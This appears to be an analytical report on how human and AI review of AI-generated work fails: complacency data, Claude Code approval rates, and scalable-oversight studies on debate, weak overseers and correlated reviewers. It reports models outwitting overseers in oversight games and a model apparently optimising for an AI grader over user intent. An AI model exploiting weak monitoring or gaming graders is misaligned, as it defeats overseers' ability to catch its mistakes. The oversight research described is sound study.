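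The largest increase in code output was at Anthropic, an AI company. Its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. The engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

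Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours. So either people read each line far less closely, or software does much of the checking. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, though, because models tend to write longer code than people. Some of the code may also be tests or short-lived experiments that need little review.

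### Who does the checking

The formula assumes that the same person writes the request and reviews the result, but these are often different people. Someone who does both has a reason to delegate only as much as she can check. When somebody else does the reviewing, the requester sees only part of the total work.

In an invented example, a volunteer spends five minutes asking an agent for a change to an open-source project and submits it without reading it. The maintainer takes ten minutes to review each submission, and could write such a change herself in 50 minutes. If she accepts one in ten, each accepted change takes 50 minutes of the volunteer's time and 100 minutes of hers. A more capable model could raise the acceptance rate to 50%, which would cut her review time per accepted change to 20 minutes and make the volunteer's submissions save her time. But a change that takes five minutes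 to request attracts more contributors, and with 30 submissions a day she would spend five hours reviewing, whatever share she accepted.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used articles and online discussions by software developers to build a theory of how agents affect code review. One recurring worry is that low-quality AI contributions overwhelm open-source maintainers, who do the checking while somebody else gets the credit for contributing. These sources show what developers argue, but they don't measure how many maintainers face the problem.

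Agarwal and colleagues also examined activity on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of accepted agent-written changes without human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the rate for human-written changes. Faros found the opposite in companies, but it followed teams as they used more AI and counted all their changes.

On GitHub, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written changes examined only by their author. It is debatable whether this counts as independent review. The developer did not write the code and can judge it with fresh eyes, but she has the same blind spots as when she wrote the request, so she may well not check for a requirement she forgot then.

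A colleague or maintainer who reviews the result has her own requirements. The contributor may be happy with a change that the maintainer rejects because it duplicates something elsewhere in the project. The agent can therefore infer everything its user wants and still fail to satisfy the person who has to maintain the code. This may be why 57.5% of the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey based their initial trust in an AI-written change on the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, while 32.3% considered the reputation of the AI tool.

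The person who checks the work isn't always the one held responsible for mistakes. Kerner reports that 48% of respondents to the LeadDev survey would hold the person who requested a change responsible for it in production if one agent wrote it, another reviewed it and an automatic system merged it, while 14% would hold the person who approved it responsible. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of reviewers said that unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. Reviewers can usually ask a human author why the code works as it does, but the person who requested an agent's change may not know, so the reviewer has to work it out alone.

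## Why people check less as systems become more reliable

The previous section assumed that a reviewer catches a fixed share of mistakes, but that share depends partly on what she expects to find. Someone who found mistakes in three of an agent's last ten results will probably read the next one carefully. After a hundred good results in a row, she may only skim it. A more accurate model then makes fewer mistakes, but she misses a larger share of them.

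### Complacency and bias

*Automation complacency* occurs when people monitor an automated system less because they have come to expect it to work. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to *omission errors*, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, and *commission errors*, where a person follows the system's advice despite contradictory evidence.

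Suppose an agent asks a user to approve a list of recordings to delete, and the list includes an interview that a colleague needs. If she overlooks the interview because the agent didn't warn her about it, she makes an omission error. If she approves the list despite having a message from the colleague asking her to keep the interview, she makes a commission error.

Both problems are more likely when mistakes are rare, because checking seldom turns anything up. A user who catches 70% of mistakes finds one in about every 14 results when 10% of results are wrong, but only one in about every 71 when 2% are wrong. Checking a result that is probably fine also takes time and attention away from her other work. And she learns from experience to trust the system. A failure tends to change people's behaviour more than a stretch of good performance does, but people see fewer failures when a system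 is more reliable.

### Control rooms and cockpits

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something unusual happens. But people are bad at watching a display that barely changes, and an operator who rarely runs the process by hand loses the skill needed to take over. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's first irony, that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

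In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do to people doing it without one. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and those with the computer had a far lower response rate than those who relied only on their instruments.

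*Automation*, a study from a NASA research programme, compared people's responses to the same events with and without an automated aid. The aid caused omission errors that people didn't otherwise make, so general carelessness can't explain them. When the aid made no error, though, people who had it did modestly better than people without it. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious each failure is.

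In their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias both result from how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring. In one experiment they discuss, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated between high and low. Both problems affected experts as well as novices, and neither simple practice nor instructions reliably solved them.

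Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As systems took over more of a task, people had less work and did better in routine operation, but they knew less about what was going on and did worse when the system failed. The harm was most likely once a system moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

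Agents are well past that point, since they both choose actions and carry them out. But the meta-analysis is about how much of the work a system does, not how reliable it is. Both tend to increase with more capable models, because people give larger tasks to a model that fails less often.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the experiment that most directly varied the quality of an AI system. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured mathematical skills, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters received a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

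Dell'Acqua randomly assigned participants to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate their AI was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI's recommendations, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI, spent less time on each application and were less accurate. However, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. The lower scores may partly reflect recruiters who made the right choice but felt less sure.

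Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with any of the three AIs did better on average than those without one. Those with the perfect AI did best, even though they sometimes overruled it. The loss of attention therefore cancelled the gain from a better system only in the middle of the range, where the AI was good enough to trust but still needed correcting. Accounts of the experiment sometimes overstate this loss. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

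Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI. They were more likely to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was often wrong but hurt when it was always right.

Dell'Acqua also gives a mathematical model in which better AI leads to worse decisions even though nobody is careless. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and a careful check always finds the right answer but reduces that value by 0.1. If the AI's advice has a 15% chance of being wrong, following it is worth 0.85 on average and checking is worth 0.9, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI lowers that chance to 5%, following its advice is worth 0.95, so the recruiter stops checking and is wrong 5% of the time.

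### Counting the mistakes nobody notices

As before, $w$ is the share of results that are wrong and $d$ the share of those that the reviewer catches. Among $N$ results, the number of unnoticed mistakes is

$$U = N\,w\,(1-d)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 results. The first row is a weaker model with an attentive reviewer.

| Results that are wrong | Mistakes caught | Unnoticed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
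| 10% | 70% | 30 |
| 5% | 20% | 40 |
| 3.75% | 20% | 30 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 |
| 2% | 70% | 6 |

If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 20%, a model that halves the errors leaves more unnoticed mistakes than before. One that reduces them to 2% leaves about half as many. The break-even point is 3.75%, because the share of mistakes that slip through has risen from 30% to 80%. In general, a better model helps only if

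$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{old}}} < \frac{1-d_{\text{old}}}{1-d_{\text{new}}}$$

In other words, the share of results that are wrong must fall by a larger factor than the share of mistakes she misses rises.

The harm from inattention is limited because a reviewer can, at worst, miss every mistake. In this example, once fewer than 3% of results are wrong, fewer mistakes go unnoticed than before, even if she stops checking altogether. For the same number of results, a large enough improvement in the model therefore always outweighs complacency, though a small one may not.

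But the user may also delegate more work. If she gives the model with 2% errors four times as much work and catches 20% of its mistakes, she misses 64, compared with 30 before. Each result is more likely to be right, but she has more than twice as many undetected mistakes to deal with later.

### How people check current models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed 46 people questions along with the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a short explanation of each. The researchers analysed the 122 questions on which the model was least confident, where human judgement should matter most. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

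The suggestions were still useful. When the model was right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% without help to 60.9% with it. When the model was wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. So people didn't do worse overall than they would have alone, but they were bad at telling good advice from bad.

Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. They did harm on some tedious questions that a careful person could have answered alone, because people used the suggestion as a shortcut. The participants weren't experts. Xu and colleagues also tested only one model, so the study doesn't show how people's behaviour changes as a model becomes more reliable.

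When people use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for their own work, it can ask them to approve each action before it takes it. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Another Anthropic report puts the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful reading. If only five in 1,000 prompts are harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 99.5% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to plant a harmful action and see who objects. Anthropic hired a research vendor to do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

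The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Each saw only one dangerous command, and people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers and not only growing fatigue. Anthropic also published the figures to justify its decision to stop asking users, by default, to approve each action. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wants more independent confirmation of the security claims Anthropic made in the same post.

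Users still check some things, though. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan comes before the work starts and describes what the agent is about to do in terms users can compare with what they want, whereas a prompt to run a single command comes in the middle of the work and may be one of dozens.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Over the same period, they began to interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

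Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to active monitoring, in which users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, since someone who no longer approves actions has to interrupt to stop one. But not every interruption corrects a mistake. Users interrupted to add missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in roughly three turns out of a hundred. The data don't show how many turns needed either.

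Growing trust seems to explain some of the change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that people were gradually letting existing models do more. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged success in that comparison, so the figures don't rule out that people also missed more mistakes.

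People also supervise complex work less closely than simple work. On Anthropic's service for software developers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but the difference may also be partly because experienced users do more of the complex work.

The agent partly decides when a person should look. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask the user something more than twice as often as users interrupt it. Anthropic notes that it may not stop at the right moments. Across all tasks, only 13% of its stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. A user who relies on these stops to know when to pay attention will miss the cases where the agent is confident and wrong, such as those where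 coding agents acted on the wrong target.

### When checking less makes sense

Checking less is often a sensible response to a better system. Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to check a result and catches 70% of mistakes, and each mistake she misses adds five more hours of work than one she catches. If 10% of results are wrong, a ten-minute check saves 21 minutes on average. If 2% are wrong, it saves only about four. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 4.8% of results are wrong, as long as the mistakes are no more serious than these.

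The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model makes the same calculation. Decisions become less accurate when the recruiter stops checking, but their average value, minus the effort of checking, rises from 0.9 to 0.95. But a mistake may harm someone else, such as an applicant whom the AI wrongly rejects, who gains nothing from the time the recruiter saves.

Telling people to be more suspicious isn't a good general remedy either. In Xu and colleagues' study, people rejected 39% of the wrong suggestions and 23% of the right ones. At those rates, if a model gave 1,000 answers and 95% were right, people would reject about 20 wrong answers and nearly 220 right ones. They need a way to tell which results deserve a closer look.

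To check the right amount, users also need to adjust to the stakes and know roughly how often the model is wrong. If a missed mistake would take 20 hours to fix, for example because someone would have to record interviews again, checking is worthwhile even at a 2% error rate. People do seem to give more attention to some important decisions, as with the rejected plans, but the dangerous commands suggest that they don't reliably notice when a routine prompt has become an important one.

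Once people stop checking a model's answers, it is harder for them to know how often it is wrong. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who could solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learned whether an answer was correct only by verifying it, and unverified answers gave them a vaguer and more favourable impression of the AI. When users could see others accepting answers unchecked, and this made them more likely to do the same, measured overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, where 1 would mean accepting a completely wrong answer every time.

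Biswas built these rules into the simulation, so its results show what would follow from the rules, not how people behave. But the first rule is hard to avoid in real life, because spot checks reveal a change in reliability slowly when mistakes are rare. A user who checks one result in ten and catches 70% of the mistakes in those she checks will find one or two per 1,000 results if 2% are wrong, and three or four if 5% are. She could use a model for months before noticing that it had become worse at her kind of task.

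### Why wrong guesses are harder to notice than crashes

When a program crashes, even an inattentive user sees the error message, but no message appears when a model guesses wrong about what she wanted. To notice the mistake, she has to compare the result with what she had in mind, and she may never have put the missing requirement into words.

The volunteers in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator could check their instruments to find out what was happening. A user checking whether an agent understood her request can only compare its interpretation with her own sense of what she wants. Reading the result may not be enough, since people sometimes look at contradictory information without taking it in. A user can read a whole list of files to delete, including a colleague's interview, and still approve it.

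Good writing makes such mistakes harder to see, because a report on the wrong patients can look as finished as one on the right patients. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that language models state false information as fluently and confidently as true information, and that users can mistake polished style for reliability. It adds that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an output without proper checks when a task demands more than they can give.

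More capable models can therefore lower the share of mistakes that people catch, even if people are just as attentive. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 results wrong. In 80 of them it made a plain error, and the user catches 80% of those. In the other 20 it misread what she wanted, and she catches 30% of those. She catches 70 mistakes and misses 30, as in the first row of the table.

Now suppose a better model makes only eight plain errors but misreads her just as often.

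| | Plain errors missed | Misreadings missed | Share of all mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 16 | 14 | 70% |
| Better model, same attention | about 2 | 14 | 44% |
| Better model, half the attention | about 5 | 17 | 22% |

In the last row, the share she catches of each kind of mistake has halved. She still misses fewer mistakes than with the weaker model, about 22 compared with 30, but more than three quarters of those she misses are now misreadings. A model that was also better at inferring or asking what she wanted would reduce the misreadings too. Better execution alone doesn't reduce them, and it removes the visible errors that used to remind her to check.

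These mistakes are also largely missing from companies' data. In its study of 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic couldn't ask users whether they had got what they wanted. It counted a user's confirmation as evidence of success, so someone who was satisfied with the wrong result could raise the measured success rate.

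## Whether AI reviewers can take over the checking

If people read less carefully as models improve, another model could do some of the reading for them. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge well alone, usually with help from other AI systems. If these methods work, review could take a person no more time even as the work grows longer and harder.

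People hope AI reviewers can take over the checking because judging work is often easier than producing it. Confirming with a calculator that 89 times 97 is 8,633 is quicker than finding those two factors. A reviewer that points to the one faulty line in a 2,000-line program saves the user from reading the rest. More capable models should also be better reviewers, so the reviewing would improve along with the work being checked.

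### Critique, debate and smaller questions

In the simplest method, a model lists the faults in a result, and a person only has to confirm them. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to do this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, and larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The measurements also suggested that models could detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques.

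A critique can be wrong too, and a person may accept it because it sounds right, as people did with 61% of the wrong suggestions in Xu and colleagues' study. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding an opponent. One model gives an answer, and another attacks its weakest step. The first model defends that step, the opponent attacks the weakest part of the defence, and so on until the dispute is small enough for a human judge to check. The judge never has to follow the whole argument. The method works only if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

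Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks an answer directly can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct solution is quick to verify. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is far larger. PSPACE includes questions such as whether a player can force a win in certain games. A complete winning strategy may be too long for the judge to read, but a debate follows only one line of play through it.

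In an early experiment on AI debate, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% without a debate to 88.9% with one. Khan and colleagues later tried debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who could not read the text under discussion reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate.

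People can also break a judgement into smaller ones. To check the summary of a book, one person can compare each chapter's summary with its chapter, and another can compare the book's summary with the chapter summaries, so nobody has to read everything. But the smaller judgements may leave out the question that matters. In the deletion example, people can check that every file on the list is past its retention date without anyone asking about unfinished work.

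### When the judge is weaker than the model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had language models play each other at four games and rated them with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If $E_G$ is the overseer's rating at a game and $E_H$ is its opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

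$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then estimated how each rating rises with a model's general ability, which they took from users' votes on the Arena website.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge without access to the source material picked a winner. More capable judges chose the right answer more often on three of four sets of questions. The debaters' general ability made little difference, which is encouraging for human judges, whose ability stays the same as models improve. Even so, when the judge was 400 points weaker in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the other three games, where a model tries to outwit its overseer, the estimated success rates were between 9% and 14%.

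The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. As an invented example, suppose checking is so much easier than producing that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the overseer has no advantage left and succeeds half the time. Adding a model halfway between them raises the success rate to 58%, because each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time.

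Without the initial advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6%. A chain of AI reviewers can therefore help only where checking is easier. The models in the study are old, so the formula is more useful than the exact rates.

### The reviewer reads the same request

The researchers in all these experiments had a right answer to score against, but a user's request often doesn't determine one. Suppose a second model reviews the agent's list of recordings to delete. It can compare every file with the retention date and catch any that the agent included by mistake. But if it has only the information the agent had, it has no basis for rejecting a correct list of expired recordings, even though 40 of the hundred people don't want that list.

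Let $x$ be everything the agent could see, $g$ the user's goal and $v$ the reviewer's verdict. If the reviewer works from $x$ alone, then

$$P(g \mid x, v) = P(g \mid x)$$

The verdict adds no information about what the user wants, so the best guess still suits only 60 people. More reviewers or longer reasoning wouldn't change this. If two debaters argued at length about whether "delete" allows archiving, the judge would learn at most which reading is more common.

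A reviewer can still improve on an agent that made poor use of $x$ or didn't look far enough. If the agent never opened the task list and the reviewer does, the best guess suits 81 people. So the reviewer can help with discoverable requirements, and it can enforce any written standard. How much of the checking an AI reviewer can take over therefore depends on how much of the user's standard is written down or discoverable.

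### Code that passes the tests and is still wrong

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible mistakes. In November 2026, three Claude models each reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. The reviewers had the original problem description and the full code, and could run commands and write their own tests. All 90 changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. But according to stricter tests, which the researchers corrected by hand in some cases, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

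Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table shows the share of wrong changes that the reviewers accepted.

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Average cost per review, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 4.4 to 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2.3 to 4.7 cents |
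| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 0.2 to 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, but 45% of the wrong changes got through even at the best setting. Opus caught only one more at high effort than at medium. The reviewers rarely rejected correct changes. Opus rejected two of the 35 at every setting, and Haiku at medium effort rejected the most, seven.

Such a reviewer can still be worth having at a few cents per review. Suppose 167 of 1,000 changes are wrong, about the share that the stricter tests find among Django changes that pass the benchmark. At the rates for Opus at high effort, the reviewer would reject about 139 changes, of which 91 are wrong. A person who read only the rejected changes would have far less to read, but 76 wrong changes would go through without a person checking them.

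Many of the wrong changes that reviewers accepted may have broken requirements that nobody had stated. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the problem description required the behaviour that each change got wrong. It answered yes for six changes, no for 32 and unclear for 14. (The other three failed no test, so it didn't judge them.) Across the nine combinations of model and effort, reviewers accepted the wrong changes 31% of the time when the description required the behaviour and 65% of the time when it didn't. Six changes are a small sample, and only one model classified them. But we would expect this pattern if reviewers can enforce stated requirements and have to guess at the rest.

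The reviewers often noticed the problem in changes they wrongly accepted. Of the 290 such reviews, 111 described the defect that made the change wrong, and another 64 described part of it. These reviewers may have needed more help judging whether the user would mind a defect than finding it. Shen and colleagues did not classify why the reviewers let the defects pass, so some of these acceptances may be errors of judgement. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness that runs an AI review on every code change.

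### Standards that experts haven't written down

It is harder to write down a standard for judging research proposals than for judging code. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Models have to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

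Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 results, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests. Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort, so more reasoning helped it, but the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at different effort levels did not improve as consistently.

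The lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even that score doesn't show that the model judges worse than chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. The 77% applies only to the clearest cases, after people had talked. The models had no such discussion, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. A user who wants an AI reviewer to apply her taste in proposals may first have to work out what her taste is.

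One of the models' mistakes resembles the agent's mistake with the recordings. The models judged proposals against the wording of a question instead of by what the researchers cared about. Each proposal answered a short question, and both people and models had instructions not to focus on how well it did so. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on how well they answered it in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the questions differed. With the question removed, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared one rose by 17 percentage points.

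Current models do much better at research when someone has defined success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared experiments designed by 20 models and 24 human experts for eight research problems with measurable outcomes. The best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents develop ways to reduce ten alignment failures that benchmarks could measure, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Both studies tested doing research rather than reviewing it, so they aren't directly comparable with TASTE, but they suggest that general research ability isn't what limits the models' performance on TASTE.

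### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the author. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of them, which leaves 20. A second, independent reviewer who is equally good would leave four. But suppose both reviewers share the author's misunderstanding in half of the wrong results and never catch those, but still catch 80% of the rest. One reviewer then leaves 60 and two leave 52, so the second adds little.

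Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for whether the models gave the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

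Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

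The study measured similarity between old models on multiple-choice questions with right answers, so it doesn't show how often two models misread a user in the same way. But Parikh found that models tend to name the same tree and the same second-choice condiment, which suggests that they also make the same guesses on questions without a right answer. Companies that have one agent review another's code, as in Kerner's survey question about responsibility, may therefore get less independent checking than they expect.

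*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human peer reviewers of scientific papers. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined score for correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 got 60.0% and each paper's top-rated human reviewer got 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had raised. But reviews by different AI models overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for reviews by different people. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel would therefore broaden the range of issues raised, while replacing the panel with several models would probably narrow it.

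The AI reviewers' most common errors included not knowing how researchers in a particular subfield normally work and exaggerating minor issues. In both cases, the reviewers failed to apply an unwritten standard. Specialists know which shortcuts their colleagues accept, but papers seldom explain them.

Developers who use AI reviewers to train models may build the shared guess into the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model. But if a grader is wrong about what people want, a model that gets better at scoring well with it will not get closer to what they want.

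### Sending only the open points to the user

An AI reviewer can notice that a user's request leaves something open without knowing what she wants. It could tell her that the agent took "old" to mean past the retention date, made no exception for unfinished work and deleted the files without archiving them. She could read those three points in a minute, while the full list of files might take ten. The points also give her specific choices to compare with what she wants, which a finished result often doesn't.

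A reviewer could find such points by having several models interpret the request separately and asking the user only where they differ. This works if the models' readings vary in the same way as what people want. Suppose each of five attempts has a 60% chance of following the first reading of the deletion request, 30% the second and 10% the third. All five would agree only 8% of the time, so the reviewer would nearly always see that the request is ambiguous. If the chances were instead 90%, 8% and 2%, because the models favour the most common reading, all five would agree 59% of the time. In those cases the reviewer would have nothing to ask, although 40 of the hundred people want something else. Asking a model directly to look for other readings may work better than waiting for disagreement.

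Experiments have tested parts of this idea. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to where people needed a warning. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they sent whole questions to people when GPT-5-mini was unsure. Together, the people and the model got 69.3% of answers right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and the model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions.

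Splitting the questions worked better. GPT-5-mini broke each question into parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People then answered the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined everything into a final answer. On the questions where the model's confidence had been lowest, this method was more accurate than unaided people by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts, 18 for a very hard academic exam and 10 for factual questions that required a search.

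The method didn't help at all on three tests of whether an AI system was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues think the parts covered what the conversation was about but left out whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A list of assumptions could fail in the same way, by including several harmless choices and omitting the one the user would reject. The experiment's questions also had right answers, and no participant had a wish of their own that the model had to discover, so we can't tell from the experiment how often users would find their missing requirement on such a list.

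Shen and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers could already supply much of the information users need. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 175 described all or part of the defect in their comments. A user wouldn't see those comments if the system reported only "accept", but passing on every comment would give her more to read, including many concerns she doesn't share. The reviewer would therefore still need some idea of which concerns matter to her.

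Solving that problem could save users a lot of time. The user who delegates 16 tasks a day spends 160 of her 320 minutes reviewing results. If an AI reviewer reliably caught the plain errors and gave her, for each task, a list of open points that took a minute to review, her reviewing time would fall to 16 minutes and her total to 176. She would spend most of that time saying what she wants, either before the work or in response to the list, and fixing results that don't match it.

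She can avoid answering the same question twice by writing the answer down. Once the retention policy says that recordings from unfinished projects must stay, a reviewer that reads the policy can find the exception and enforce it in every later request. Somebody still has to notice that the policy needs the exception, decide what it should say and update it when the organisation's needs change.
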